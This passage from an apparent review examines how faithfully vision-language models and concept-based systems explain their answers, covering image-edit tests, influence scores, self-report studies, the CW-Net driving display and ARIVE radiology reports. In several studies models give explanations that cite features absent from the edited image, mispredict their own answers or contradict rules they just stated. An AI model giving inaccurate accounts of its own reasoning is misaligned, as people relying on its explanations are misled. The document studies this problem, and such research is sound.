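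2. A language model picks out the object or attribute that the explanation presents as decisive.
3. An image editor changes that item and leaves the rest of the picture alone.
4. The model answers and explains again from the edited image, and a language model judges the result.

The judge gives two marks, each 0 or 1. A is 1 if the new answer fits the edit, and E is 1 if the new explanation reflects it. The consistency score averages their product over the k edited concepts:

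CCS = (1/k) Σᵢ Aᵢ · Eᵢ

In one example, the model was asked which sport a photograph showed, and it answered "rugby" and cited the oval ball. When the editor replaced the ball with a round soccer ball, the model again answered "rugby" and cited an oval ball, so it scored 0. In another, a model dated a street scene to the 1950s by its cars. When the editor replaced them with cars from the 1990s, it answered "1990s" and cited one of the new cars, so it scored 1.

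The 2025 experiments used 120 questions from OK-VQA, a collection of questions about photographs that require general knowledge, with one edit per photograph.

| Model | Answer fits the edit | Explanation fits the edit | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
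| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The rugby result has two possible explanations, and the test can't distinguish between them. The model may have recognised the sport from the players or the pitch and added the ball because people associate it with rugby, or it may have relied on the ball and misread its shape.

The judge also sees the editing instruction but not the edited picture, so if the editor had left the ball oval, a correct answer would have scored 0. Scores also depend on which language model chooses the concepts and judges the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in that role, but 0.56 with Qwen3-235B. That difference is as large as Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over the next model in the table.

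### Edits that change too much, and cues that work together

If an edit changes several things at once, a changed answer doesn't show which of them was responsible. The 2025 instructions to the editor sometimes included such edits. One example in the prompt turns a male firefighter into a woman, replaces the hose with a cello and excludes fire and smoke.

Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, added a program that checks each edit by outlining the target object and measuring the share of pixels that changed inside and outside the outline. An edit passes if more than 10% changed inside and less than 30% outside. The 30% limit is generous, but two human annotators agreed with the program about whether an edit was valid in 90% and 95% of 128 cases.

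Replacing the oval ball with a soccer ball removes evidence for rugby but also adds evidence for soccer, and counting pixels doesn't solve this problem. If the model had switched its answer to "soccer", this would show that it responds to soccer balls, but not that the oval ball had been its reason for answering "rugby". Erasing the oval ball would test that better.

One cue can also substitute for another. Suppose a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windshield. Without the headlights, the picture still shows a car, so the answer should stay the same. In the 2025 version, the judge was instructed to treat an unchanged answer as a sign of failure. In the 2026 version, an unchanged answer can pass if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites the headlights. The researchers also edit up to two concepts in sequence, keeping the first change when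 they make the second. However, three cues can be removed in seven combinations, and a chain of two edits tests only two of them.

The new rule is fairer, but it makes a pass weaker evidence. Suppose the model recognises cars by their tyres alone. After the headlights are removed, it answers "car" and cites the tyres and the windshield. It passes, although neither the headlights nor the windshield ever affected its answer. Any model that describes the edited picture accurately and answers correctly can pass, whatever it relied on. Ding and colleagues accept that a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency.

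A further test of six models used 300 questions, which now included driving scenes and spatial puzzles. Average scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.60, with Gemini 2.5 Flash again the highest. After a single edit to the picture, Gemini's answers fitted the new version 71% of the time and its explanations 61%, so it sometimes corrected its answer while still citing something no longer in the picture. Every model did worst on the spatial questions, where Gemini scored 0.43.

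An answer can also change by chance, as may have happened in the medical tests of Steerling-8B. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is therefore poor evidence about faithfulness. Five full runs with Gemini gave an average score of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the overall score is fairly stable, though the result for any one photograph may not be.

### Measuring how much a phrase influences the prediction

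Making the change inside the network instead avoids the problems of image editing. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) do this for image classifiers with a method called FaithTrace. They have not applied it to models that generate text.

Let z be the classifier's internal vector for an image and g_c(z) the logit it gives class c. To connect z with words, they learn a linear map, h(z) = Wz + b, that brings the classifier's vectors close to CLIP's vectors for the same images. The similarity between the image and a phrase t is then

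s_t(z) = cos( h(z), t )

The gradient of this similarity with respect to z is the direction in which the vector would have to move to fit the phrase better. Scaled to length 1, it is called v_t. The influence score is

I(t) = ∇g_c(z) · v_t

This is a directional derivative, the rate at which the logit rises as z starts to move in direction v_t. Suppose z has only two numbers and the gradient of the "goldfish" logit is (2, 1). If "glass aquarium" has direction (0.8, 0.6) and "orange scales" has (0.6, −0.8), their scores are 2.2 and 0.4. FaithTrace would choose "glass aquarium" even if "orange scales" described the picture better. It did choose "glass aquarium" for one photograph of a goldfish.

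For each prediction, GPT-3.5 Turbo generates 100 short phrases from the class name, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B generates 30 from the image. A program then uses the classifier's own gradient to rank all 130 by influence and select the phrase. No part of the method learns from human-written explanations. The map from z to CLIP needs only images, and the classifier doesn't change.

Yamauchi and colleagues compared this with choosing phrases at random and with two methods that choose by similarity. Text-To-Concept compares the phrases with the whole image, and TEXTER compares them with an artificial picture of the features that mattered most to the decision. The table gives the top phrase's average influence over 1,000 images and how often that influence was negative, meaning that a small move towards the phrase would lower the logit.

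| Method | ResNet-50: influence | ResNet-50: negative | ViT: influence | ViT: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.041 | 85.5% | −0.014 | 62.1% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% | 0.024 | 42.1% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% | 0.056 | 27.4% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% | 0.138 | 0.7% |

FaithTrace was almost guaranteed to score highest, because it picks the phrase with the highest influence and the table measures influence. The results for the other methods are more informative. Between a quarter and two fifths of the phrases chosen by similarity pointed in a direction that would weaken the prediction. Most phrases in the random row had negative influence, which is strange because they were written to suit the class. The mismatch between CLIP's text and image vectors may be partly responsible.

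A second, slightly less circular test moves z by up to 32% of its length and measures the classifier's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. For ResNet-50, moving z away from FaithTrace's top three phrases lowered confidence by an average of 0.008 per step, compared with 0.004 for TEXTER. FaithTrace still did better, but its phrases had little effect on this classifier's confidence. The effect was about eight times as large in another network, DINO ViT-S/8.

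### Five ways of asking for reasons

Another approach is to ask the model for its reasons in a stricter format. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. Each prompt contained a few labelled images from two to four classes, such as breeds of cat and dog, and one new image to classify.

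The most formal condition required Description Logic, a language for definitions that a program can check. An axiom might define a Siamese cat as anything with dark ears and a light body. The model then had to list which features the new image had and which axiom they satisfied. GPT-5-thinking-mini rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, three of which appear here. "Distinctive" means the features separate the chosen class from the other options.

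| What the model had to write | Correct labels | Specific | Distinctive | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 93.8% | | | |
| A short explanation in prose | 93.6% | 3.73 | 3.69 | 4.84 |
| The fewest visible features needed | 93.1% | 3.81 | 3.62 | 4.89 |
| Features with values, and if-then rules | 92.3% | 4.14 | 3.91 | 4.72 |
| Description Logic axioms | 90.1% | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.97 |

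Accuracy fell with each step, mostly because of one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average of the other three fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%. Qwen's axioms scored 1.06 out of 5 for covering what was in the image. The model may have copied the template's placeholders instead of filling them in. If-then rules produced the most specific and distinctive explanations but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

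The judge's ratings were more reliable for some criteria than for others. Three researchers scored 192 of the explanations, and their rankings correlated with the judge's at 0.66 for distinctiveness, but only 0.38 for freedom from hallucination and 0.23 for correct counting.

Labels were correct more often when the explanation had more distinctive features. The correlation was 0.30 to 0.35 in every format except the axioms, where it was 0.21. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had found the right evidence, but the correlation could also arise if the model recognised a Siamese cat by some other means and then recalled what distinguishes the breed. None of the nine ratings involves changing a feature to see whether the label changes. The label could depend on the explanation, since the required format puts the explanation first, but testing this would require swapping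 the explanation, as others did with triplets.

### Testing what models report about themselves

A model's predictions of its own answers are also easy to check. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, either the poster or the plot summary of a film. They asked each model for the film's genres and for the answer it would give if it had both. They then supplied both and compared the model's actual answer with its prediction.

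In the median case, models predicted that their answer would change for 9.6% of films, but it changed for 70.1%. Across four tasks, answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and no answers changed in the other two. When a model stated that its input was insufficient, it was usually right, since 77.6% of those answers changed. But it gave this warning for only 13.9% of the films where the answer changed.

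Requesting the report also affected the answers and lowered the open models' performance by a median of 3.6 points. The report describes a model that has been asked to explain itself, and that model may behave differently when it only answers.

Models can also give answers that contradict a rule they have just stated. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models and people what share of an object must be coloured before the object counts as that colour, then showed them partly coloured drawings. For objects with a familiar colour, GPT-5-mini contradicted its own rule in nearly 60% of cases. In one case, it set the threshold at 50%, noted that the apple was mostly white, and answered "red". People were also inconsistent. They named a threshold of about 60% beforehand but began using the colour label at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to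 people overestimating how much of a drawing is coloured. That doesn't explain the models' inconsistency, because the models estimated the share accurately.

Explanations do still carry information about how a model behaves, even though any particular one may be wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had language models predict another model's behavior with and without that model's explanations. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

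### An edit, an influence score and a report compared

Suppose a very simple model answers "car" whenever this score is above zero:

score = 2 × headlights + 2 × tyres + 2 × number plate − 1

Each cue counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it isn't. A photograph shows headlights and tyres but no number plate, so the score is 3.

| Cue | In the photograph? | Answer after removing only this cue | Slope of the score |
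|---|---|---|---|
| Headlights | Yes | Car | 2 |
| Tyres | Yes | Car | 2 |
| Number plate | No | Nothing to remove | 2 |

As with the breakfast triplets, removing either cue alone leaves the answer unchanged. Removing both lowers the score to −1 and changes the answer, so the model needed at least one of them. An edit can therefore show that something in this picture affected this answer, but only if it removes just the intended cues and the experimenter tries the right combination.

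The slope identifies the headlights and tyres immediately because it doesn't require the answer to change, but it gives the missing number plate the same value. Like steering, it measures how strengthening a cue would affect the answer, not what the cue contributed. FaithTrace has the same weakness, since most of its candidate phrases come from the class name and its ranking doesn't check whether they are true of the image. When a classifier mislabelled a jay as a little blue heron, FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of that heron show wetlands, so the phrase probably reflects a bias in the classifier. Showing that the background caused this particular mistake would require editing the background.

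The model's own report might name the headlights, the tyres, both or the number plate, and the formula does not guarantee that the report is right. But the report can suggest a cue that nobody had thought of testing, which is how Ding and colleagues use it. Reports are also available from any model that writes text, whereas influence scores require access to a network's internal vectors. Outsiders who can only query a commercial model therefore have to rely on reports and edited pictures.

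## What the concept layer costs, and what people gain from it

Making a model base its text on named concepts usually makes it somewhat less accurate and slower to answer. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what people can do with the concepts.

### Answering without the image

Yamaguchi and Nishida measured how a strict bottleneck affects performance by having three models answer directly from the image, then from their own triplets without the image. Each cell gives the direct score followed by the score from triplets. The first four rows show percentages of correct answers, and the last shows CIDEr scores for captions.

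| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma3-12B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs (GQA) | 60.73 / 54.98 | 44.17 / 17.42 | 61.41 / 48.03 |
| Reading text in images (TextVQA) | 78.34 / 68.76 | 76.08 / 60.40 | 78.34 / 69.44 |
| Yes-or-no questions (MME) | 89.30 / 69.00 | 84.16 / 64.03 | 87.19 / 71.32 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMMU) | 42.00 / 37.78 | 38.33 / 44.56 | 47.56 / 38.56 |
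| Captions (COCO) | 21.02 / 20.83 | 33.14 / 18.94 | 52.93 / 18.96 |

Guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the fall from 89% to 69% removes about half of Qwen3-VL-8B's advantage over guessing. Relations between concepts also help little when the answer can be seen at a glance. Yamaguchi and Nishida show one such perceptual question that the model answers correctly with a list of separate concepts but incorrectly with triplets.

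The missing image explains at most part of the loss, because writing a rationale first seems to lower accuracy on these questions by itself. With ordinary chain-of-thought, which keeps the image, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.96% on GQA, three points below its score from triplets. InternVL3.5-8B scored 54.56%, so about half of its 13-point loss appeared even with the image available. Multiplying the predictions from separate triplets may lower accuracy further, since Qwen3-VL-8B did better in the small test where it was given all its triplets together.

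Gemma3-12B's 27-point loss on GQA is probably exaggerated. GQA scoring accepts only exact matches, and the model also fell to 24.64% with chain-of-thought, so some of its answers may have been right but worded differently. On MMMU, it scored higher with triplets than with direct answers, but chain-of-thought gave a similar score of 45.11%, so the gain probably came from writing something before answering.

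Larger models don't reliably lose less. Between the smallest and largest versions tested, the loss on GQA shrank from 12.8 to 8.3 points for Qwen3-VL and from 13.9 to 9.0 for InternVL3.5, but it grew from 6.2 to 12.6 for Gemma3.

### Why the caption scores differ so much

When triplets replaced the image, InternVL3.5-8B lost 34 points on captions and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 0.2. This difference is mostly due to how CIDEr scores captions.

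To compare a generated caption with those that people wrote, CIDEr lists every sequence of one to four words in each caption and gives each sequence a weight:

weight = (times it occurs in the caption) × log(number of images / number of images whose human captions contain it)

Common sequences such as "on a" get almost no weight, while "pancake" gets a lot. For sequences of n words, the score is the average cosine between the generated caption's list of weights, gₙ(c), and those of the m human captions s₁ … s_m:

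CIDErₙ(c) = (1/m) Σⱼ cos( gₙ(c), gₙ(sⱼ) )

The final score averages this over the four lengths. Researchers scale the result up, so published scores can exceed 100.

Suppose a human caption has only two words that carry weight, "pancake" with 3 and "plate" with 2. A generated caption with the same two words has a cosine of 1. If it also mentions the butter and the fork, each with a weight of 3, the cosine falls to

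13 / (√13 × √31) = 0.65

The butter and the fork are in the photograph, but mentioning them lowers the CIDEr score because the human writer left them out. CIDEr therefore rewards a model for describing an image the way the human writers did, as well as for being right. The scene-graph captioner from 2018, trained on human captions of this kind, scored 127.8 on a close variant of the metric. The three recent models all score less than half of that, though they probably recognise no less in a photograph.

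All three models score between 18.9 and 20.9 when they write from triplets. Their direct scores range from 21 to 53, so nearly all the variation in the loss comes from the direct captions. Qwen3-VL-8B's direct captions matched the human ones so poorly that removing the image could hardly lower the score. Its chain-of-thought captions scored only 3.08, compared with 51.70 for InternVL3.5-8B's. Qwen3-VL-8B had the image when it wrote them, so the low score suggests a problem of style or length.

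The tiny loss for Qwen3-VL-8B is therefore not evidence that five triplets preserve what a caption needs. Yamaguchi and Nishida attribute the drop in captioning to the loss of fine visual detail. That is surely part of the cause, but InternVL3.5-8B's 34-point drop may also reflect a change in wording. Counting the true and false statements in each caption would separate the two effects.

### Response times

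On a harder version of the multiple-choice test, answering directly took 1.17 seconds, answering from triplets took 7.89 seconds and using chain-of-thought took 9.72 seconds. Using triplets was faster than chain-of-thought partly because the second stage doesn't process the image. Raising the limit from five triplets to ten makes the method slower.

Rationale-Enhanced Decoding also requires the model to generate a rationale first, because it multiplies a prediction from the image by one from the rationale. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that with Gemma-3-12B it took about 1.7 times as long as direct answering, which was slightly faster than chain-of-thought. The method computes the two predictions in parallel, which saves time but uses more memory.

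### Classifying from captions

Cagliyan and colleagues compared their text-only classifier with concept models that work from image features. The last column gives the best result from those models on each collection, so it doesn't describe any single model.

| Collection | Captions only | Best image-based concept model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.42% | 97.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.14% | 92.50% |
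| Birds | 76.92% | 86.73% |
| Food | 93.68% | 92.62% |
| Flowers | 84.23% | 99.23% |
| ImageNet | 73.90% | 83.67% |

The captions score slightly higher on food and 15 points lower on flowers. One possible reason is that ingredients have everyday names, while closely related flowers may differ in shapes and shades that are hard to describe.

Cagliyan and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the systems use different image networks and some of their classifiers can see image features. For the same reason, the table doesn't show how much the bottleneck itself reduces accuracy. Measuring that would require a classifier trained on the same captioning model's image vectors. On ImageNet, they also used a larger captioning model than on the other collections and generated three captions per image instead of five to keep the work manageable.

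Training accounts for some of the accuracy too. On the birds, Yamaguchi and Nishida's triplets reached 68.02% without any training on the task.

### Keeping the image, or most of the original vectors

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested Rationale-Enhanced Decoding with four models on seven benchmarks, which give eight scores per model, using both prose descriptions and scene graphs as rationales. Unlike the strict bottleneck, the method usually raised scores, beating direct answering in 62 of the 64 comparisons. When the models read the image and the rationale in a single prompt, they scored below direct answering in 37 of the 64.

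Many of the gains are only one or two percentage points. On TextVQA, for example, Gemma-3-12B rose from 69.81% to 71.09% with scene graphs. The gain was larger on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 64.7% to 70.6% with prose descriptions. The same descriptions in a single prompt lowered its score to 61.3%.

The largest gain seems to overstate how much scene graphs help. On SEED-I, a general test of image understanding, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 58.1% to 78.4% with scene graphs. When counting objects without them, it scored only 32%, compared with 57% for the smaller Gemma-3-4B. With scene graphs, its counting score rose to 74%. A scene graph can help with counting, but a gain of 42 points suggests that something was also wrong with the direct answers, such as their format.

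A model can improve overall and still get worse on some kinds of question. Gemma-3-4B's overall SEED-I score rose, but its score on interactions between objects fell from 72.2% to 67.0% with either kind of rationale. This drop is unexpected because scene graphs seem well suited to those questions, but it could be due to chance if the category has few questions.

A developer who chooses this design for its accuracy gives up the strict bottleneck's guarantee.

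Systems that rebuild a network's vectors from discovered concepts lose some information in the process. CFM's captions were about as good as those from the unmodified backbone, and Wittenmayer and colleagues also tested it on two tasks with no generated text. A simple classifier reached 78.9% on ImageNet using CFM's concepts and 80.2% using the original CLIP vectors. On photographs of places, CFM's concepts did slightly better, with 55.4% compared with 55.1%. In labeling the regions of an image, CFM's average overlap with the correct regions was 41.3%, compared with 41.4% for the same kind of smoothed vectors without the concepts.

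These losses are small for a dictionary that fails to account for about 27% of the variation in the vectors. Most of what it misses apparently matters little for these tasks. However, the researchers trained the classifier and the captioner on the concepts, so both could adapt to them. Performance could drop more if the rebuilt vectors were fed to a captioner trained on the originals. Doubling the dictionary from about 8,000 concepts to 16,000 didn't improve accuracy on ImageNet and made the concepts less consistent.

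### Predicting what a car will do

Even a concept layer with few drawbacks is useful only if its concepts help someone. Annotators could see a common theme in most of CFM's units, but this doesn't show that people can use those themes to anticipate mistakes. A project on self-driving cars came closer to testing that.

In September 2026, Eoin Kenny, Momchil Tomov and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional published CW-Net in *Nature*, a system that explains a planner, the neural network that takes data from a car's cameras and laser sensors and chooses a path. The researchers insert a layer of named concepts into the middle of an existing planner and make the last part use those concepts when it decides what to do, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning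 in autonomous cars* reports that the concept values feed into the stage that scores the possible paths.

CW-Net shows the driver short phrases such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". It doesn't write sentences, so no language model can add plausible details. A phrase is also quicker to read than a paragraph, which matters in a moving car. Results from CW-Net are therefore only indirect evidence about systems that generate free-text explanations.

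The module needed a lot of labelled data. The researchers trained it on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports a difference of less than 1% in driving performance from leading planners. Training on concept labels and the planner's decisions at the same time can encourage leakage.

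The researchers put CW-Net in a real car with an experienced safety driver. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. The concept was wrong about the road but explained the car's behaviour, which a display limited to true facts about the scene would not have done. The misread waffle similarly explained a wrong answer about breakfast.

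In another test, the car stopped whenever it came near a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner was reacting to the cyclist. CW-Net showed that the planner wasn't taking the cyclist into account. The planner's path would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. After seeing this, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

The cyclist test also shows that CW-Net can explain only the part of the car that its concepts control. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but in this test a system outside the planner braked the car. CW-Net was still useful because the driver could notice that an expected concept was missing, though this requires knowing which concepts should appear on the display.

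Two incidents on a track are too few to show how often such explanations help. The researchers also ran larger online studies that showed people without special training simulations of real situations on Las Vegas roads. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. Neither its article nor Tomov's gives the number of participants or the size of the improvement, and a statistically significant effect can still be small.

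The choice of planner may have made the explanations more useful than usual. Tomov says the team used an earlier experimental version of the planner that had notable gaps. People can learn more from a display when the planner often brakes for the wrong reason.

### Finding errors in radiology reports

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's reasoning steps help radiologists find wrong statements in a generated report. The system, ARIVE, surveys the whole chest X-ray, then looks more closely at one anatomical region after another. It writes an interpretation of each region before it composes the report.

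ARIVE doesn't have a concept layer in the strict sense, because its steps are prose tied to regions of the image. The image also remains available throughout. A language model created the training examples by turning existing radiology reports into 159,416 step-by-step explanations. It wrote them from known answers, so they share the weakness of WISE's training text.

In a paired review, readers found more of the erroneous reports when they could see the reasoning steps, but they took longer. The extra time could explain part of the benefit, since readers may find more errors simply by spending longer on a report. A control group that spent the same extra time with only the X-ray and report would help settle this.

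Hospitals also care how many sound reports readers flag by mistake. In an invented example, 20 of 100 reports contain an error. Without the steps, a reader flags 10 of these and 8 of the 80 sound reports, so 56% of her flags are correct. With the steps, she flags 14 faulty reports and 24 sound ones, and only 37% of her flags are correct. Readers could find more errors because the steps made them suspicious of every report, without getting any better at telling sound reports from faulty ones.

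ARIVE's steps could help readers catch mistakes by contradicting the report or by pointing to a region where the reader can see that the interpretation is wrong. Contradictions should be fairly rare. On 142 X-rays with abnormal findings, agreement between the steps and the report scored 0.894 when the training examples included the inspected regions, compared with 0.728 for text-only reasoning. Close agreement makes a report easier to trace, but it also means that a mistake in a step will usually appear in the report, and a reader who compares only the two texts would miss it.

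Huang and colleagues also measured how the reasoning affected the reports. The first score below is F1 averaged over 14 kinds of observation. The second, GREEN, weighs correct findings against clinically significant errors.

| Training | F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.412 | 0.335 |
| With text-only reasoning | 0.412 | 0.314 |
| With reasoning about inspected regions | 0.410 | 0.320 |
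| The same, with further training on rewards for accuracy | 0.437 | 0.360 |

Reasoning alone made the reports slightly worse by the second measure. The full system did best, but its last training stage rewarded accurate observations in the reasoning and the report, as well as correct locations. The fairest test of how the reasoning affects the reports would compare the full system with a model that writes only reports and is also rewarded for their accuracy.

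### Help and unwarranted trust

An explanation can also make someone accept an answer they should have rejected. In the cyclist test, the display rightly reduced the driver's trust in the planner. Suppose instead that the planner had learned to produce "close to cyclist" from the painted lines of a bicycle lane. The phrase would be correct on most roads with such lanes, so the driver would reasonably conclude that the planner recognised cyclists. The display would then make the driver less careful on a road without a bicycle lane, where the planner would miss the cyclist.

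The gains reported for CW-Net and ARIVE are in predicting behaviour and finding errors, and neither measures this kind of misplaced trust. An average improvement could even hide it. If explanations helped people in nine situations and misled them in a tenth, their predictions would improve overall, even if the tenth led to an accident.

A direct test would show people a model's wrong answers, with and without explanations, and count how often they accepted the answers. Some explanations should be true of the image but have played no part in the answer, because even a careful reader can't detect that by checking the image.
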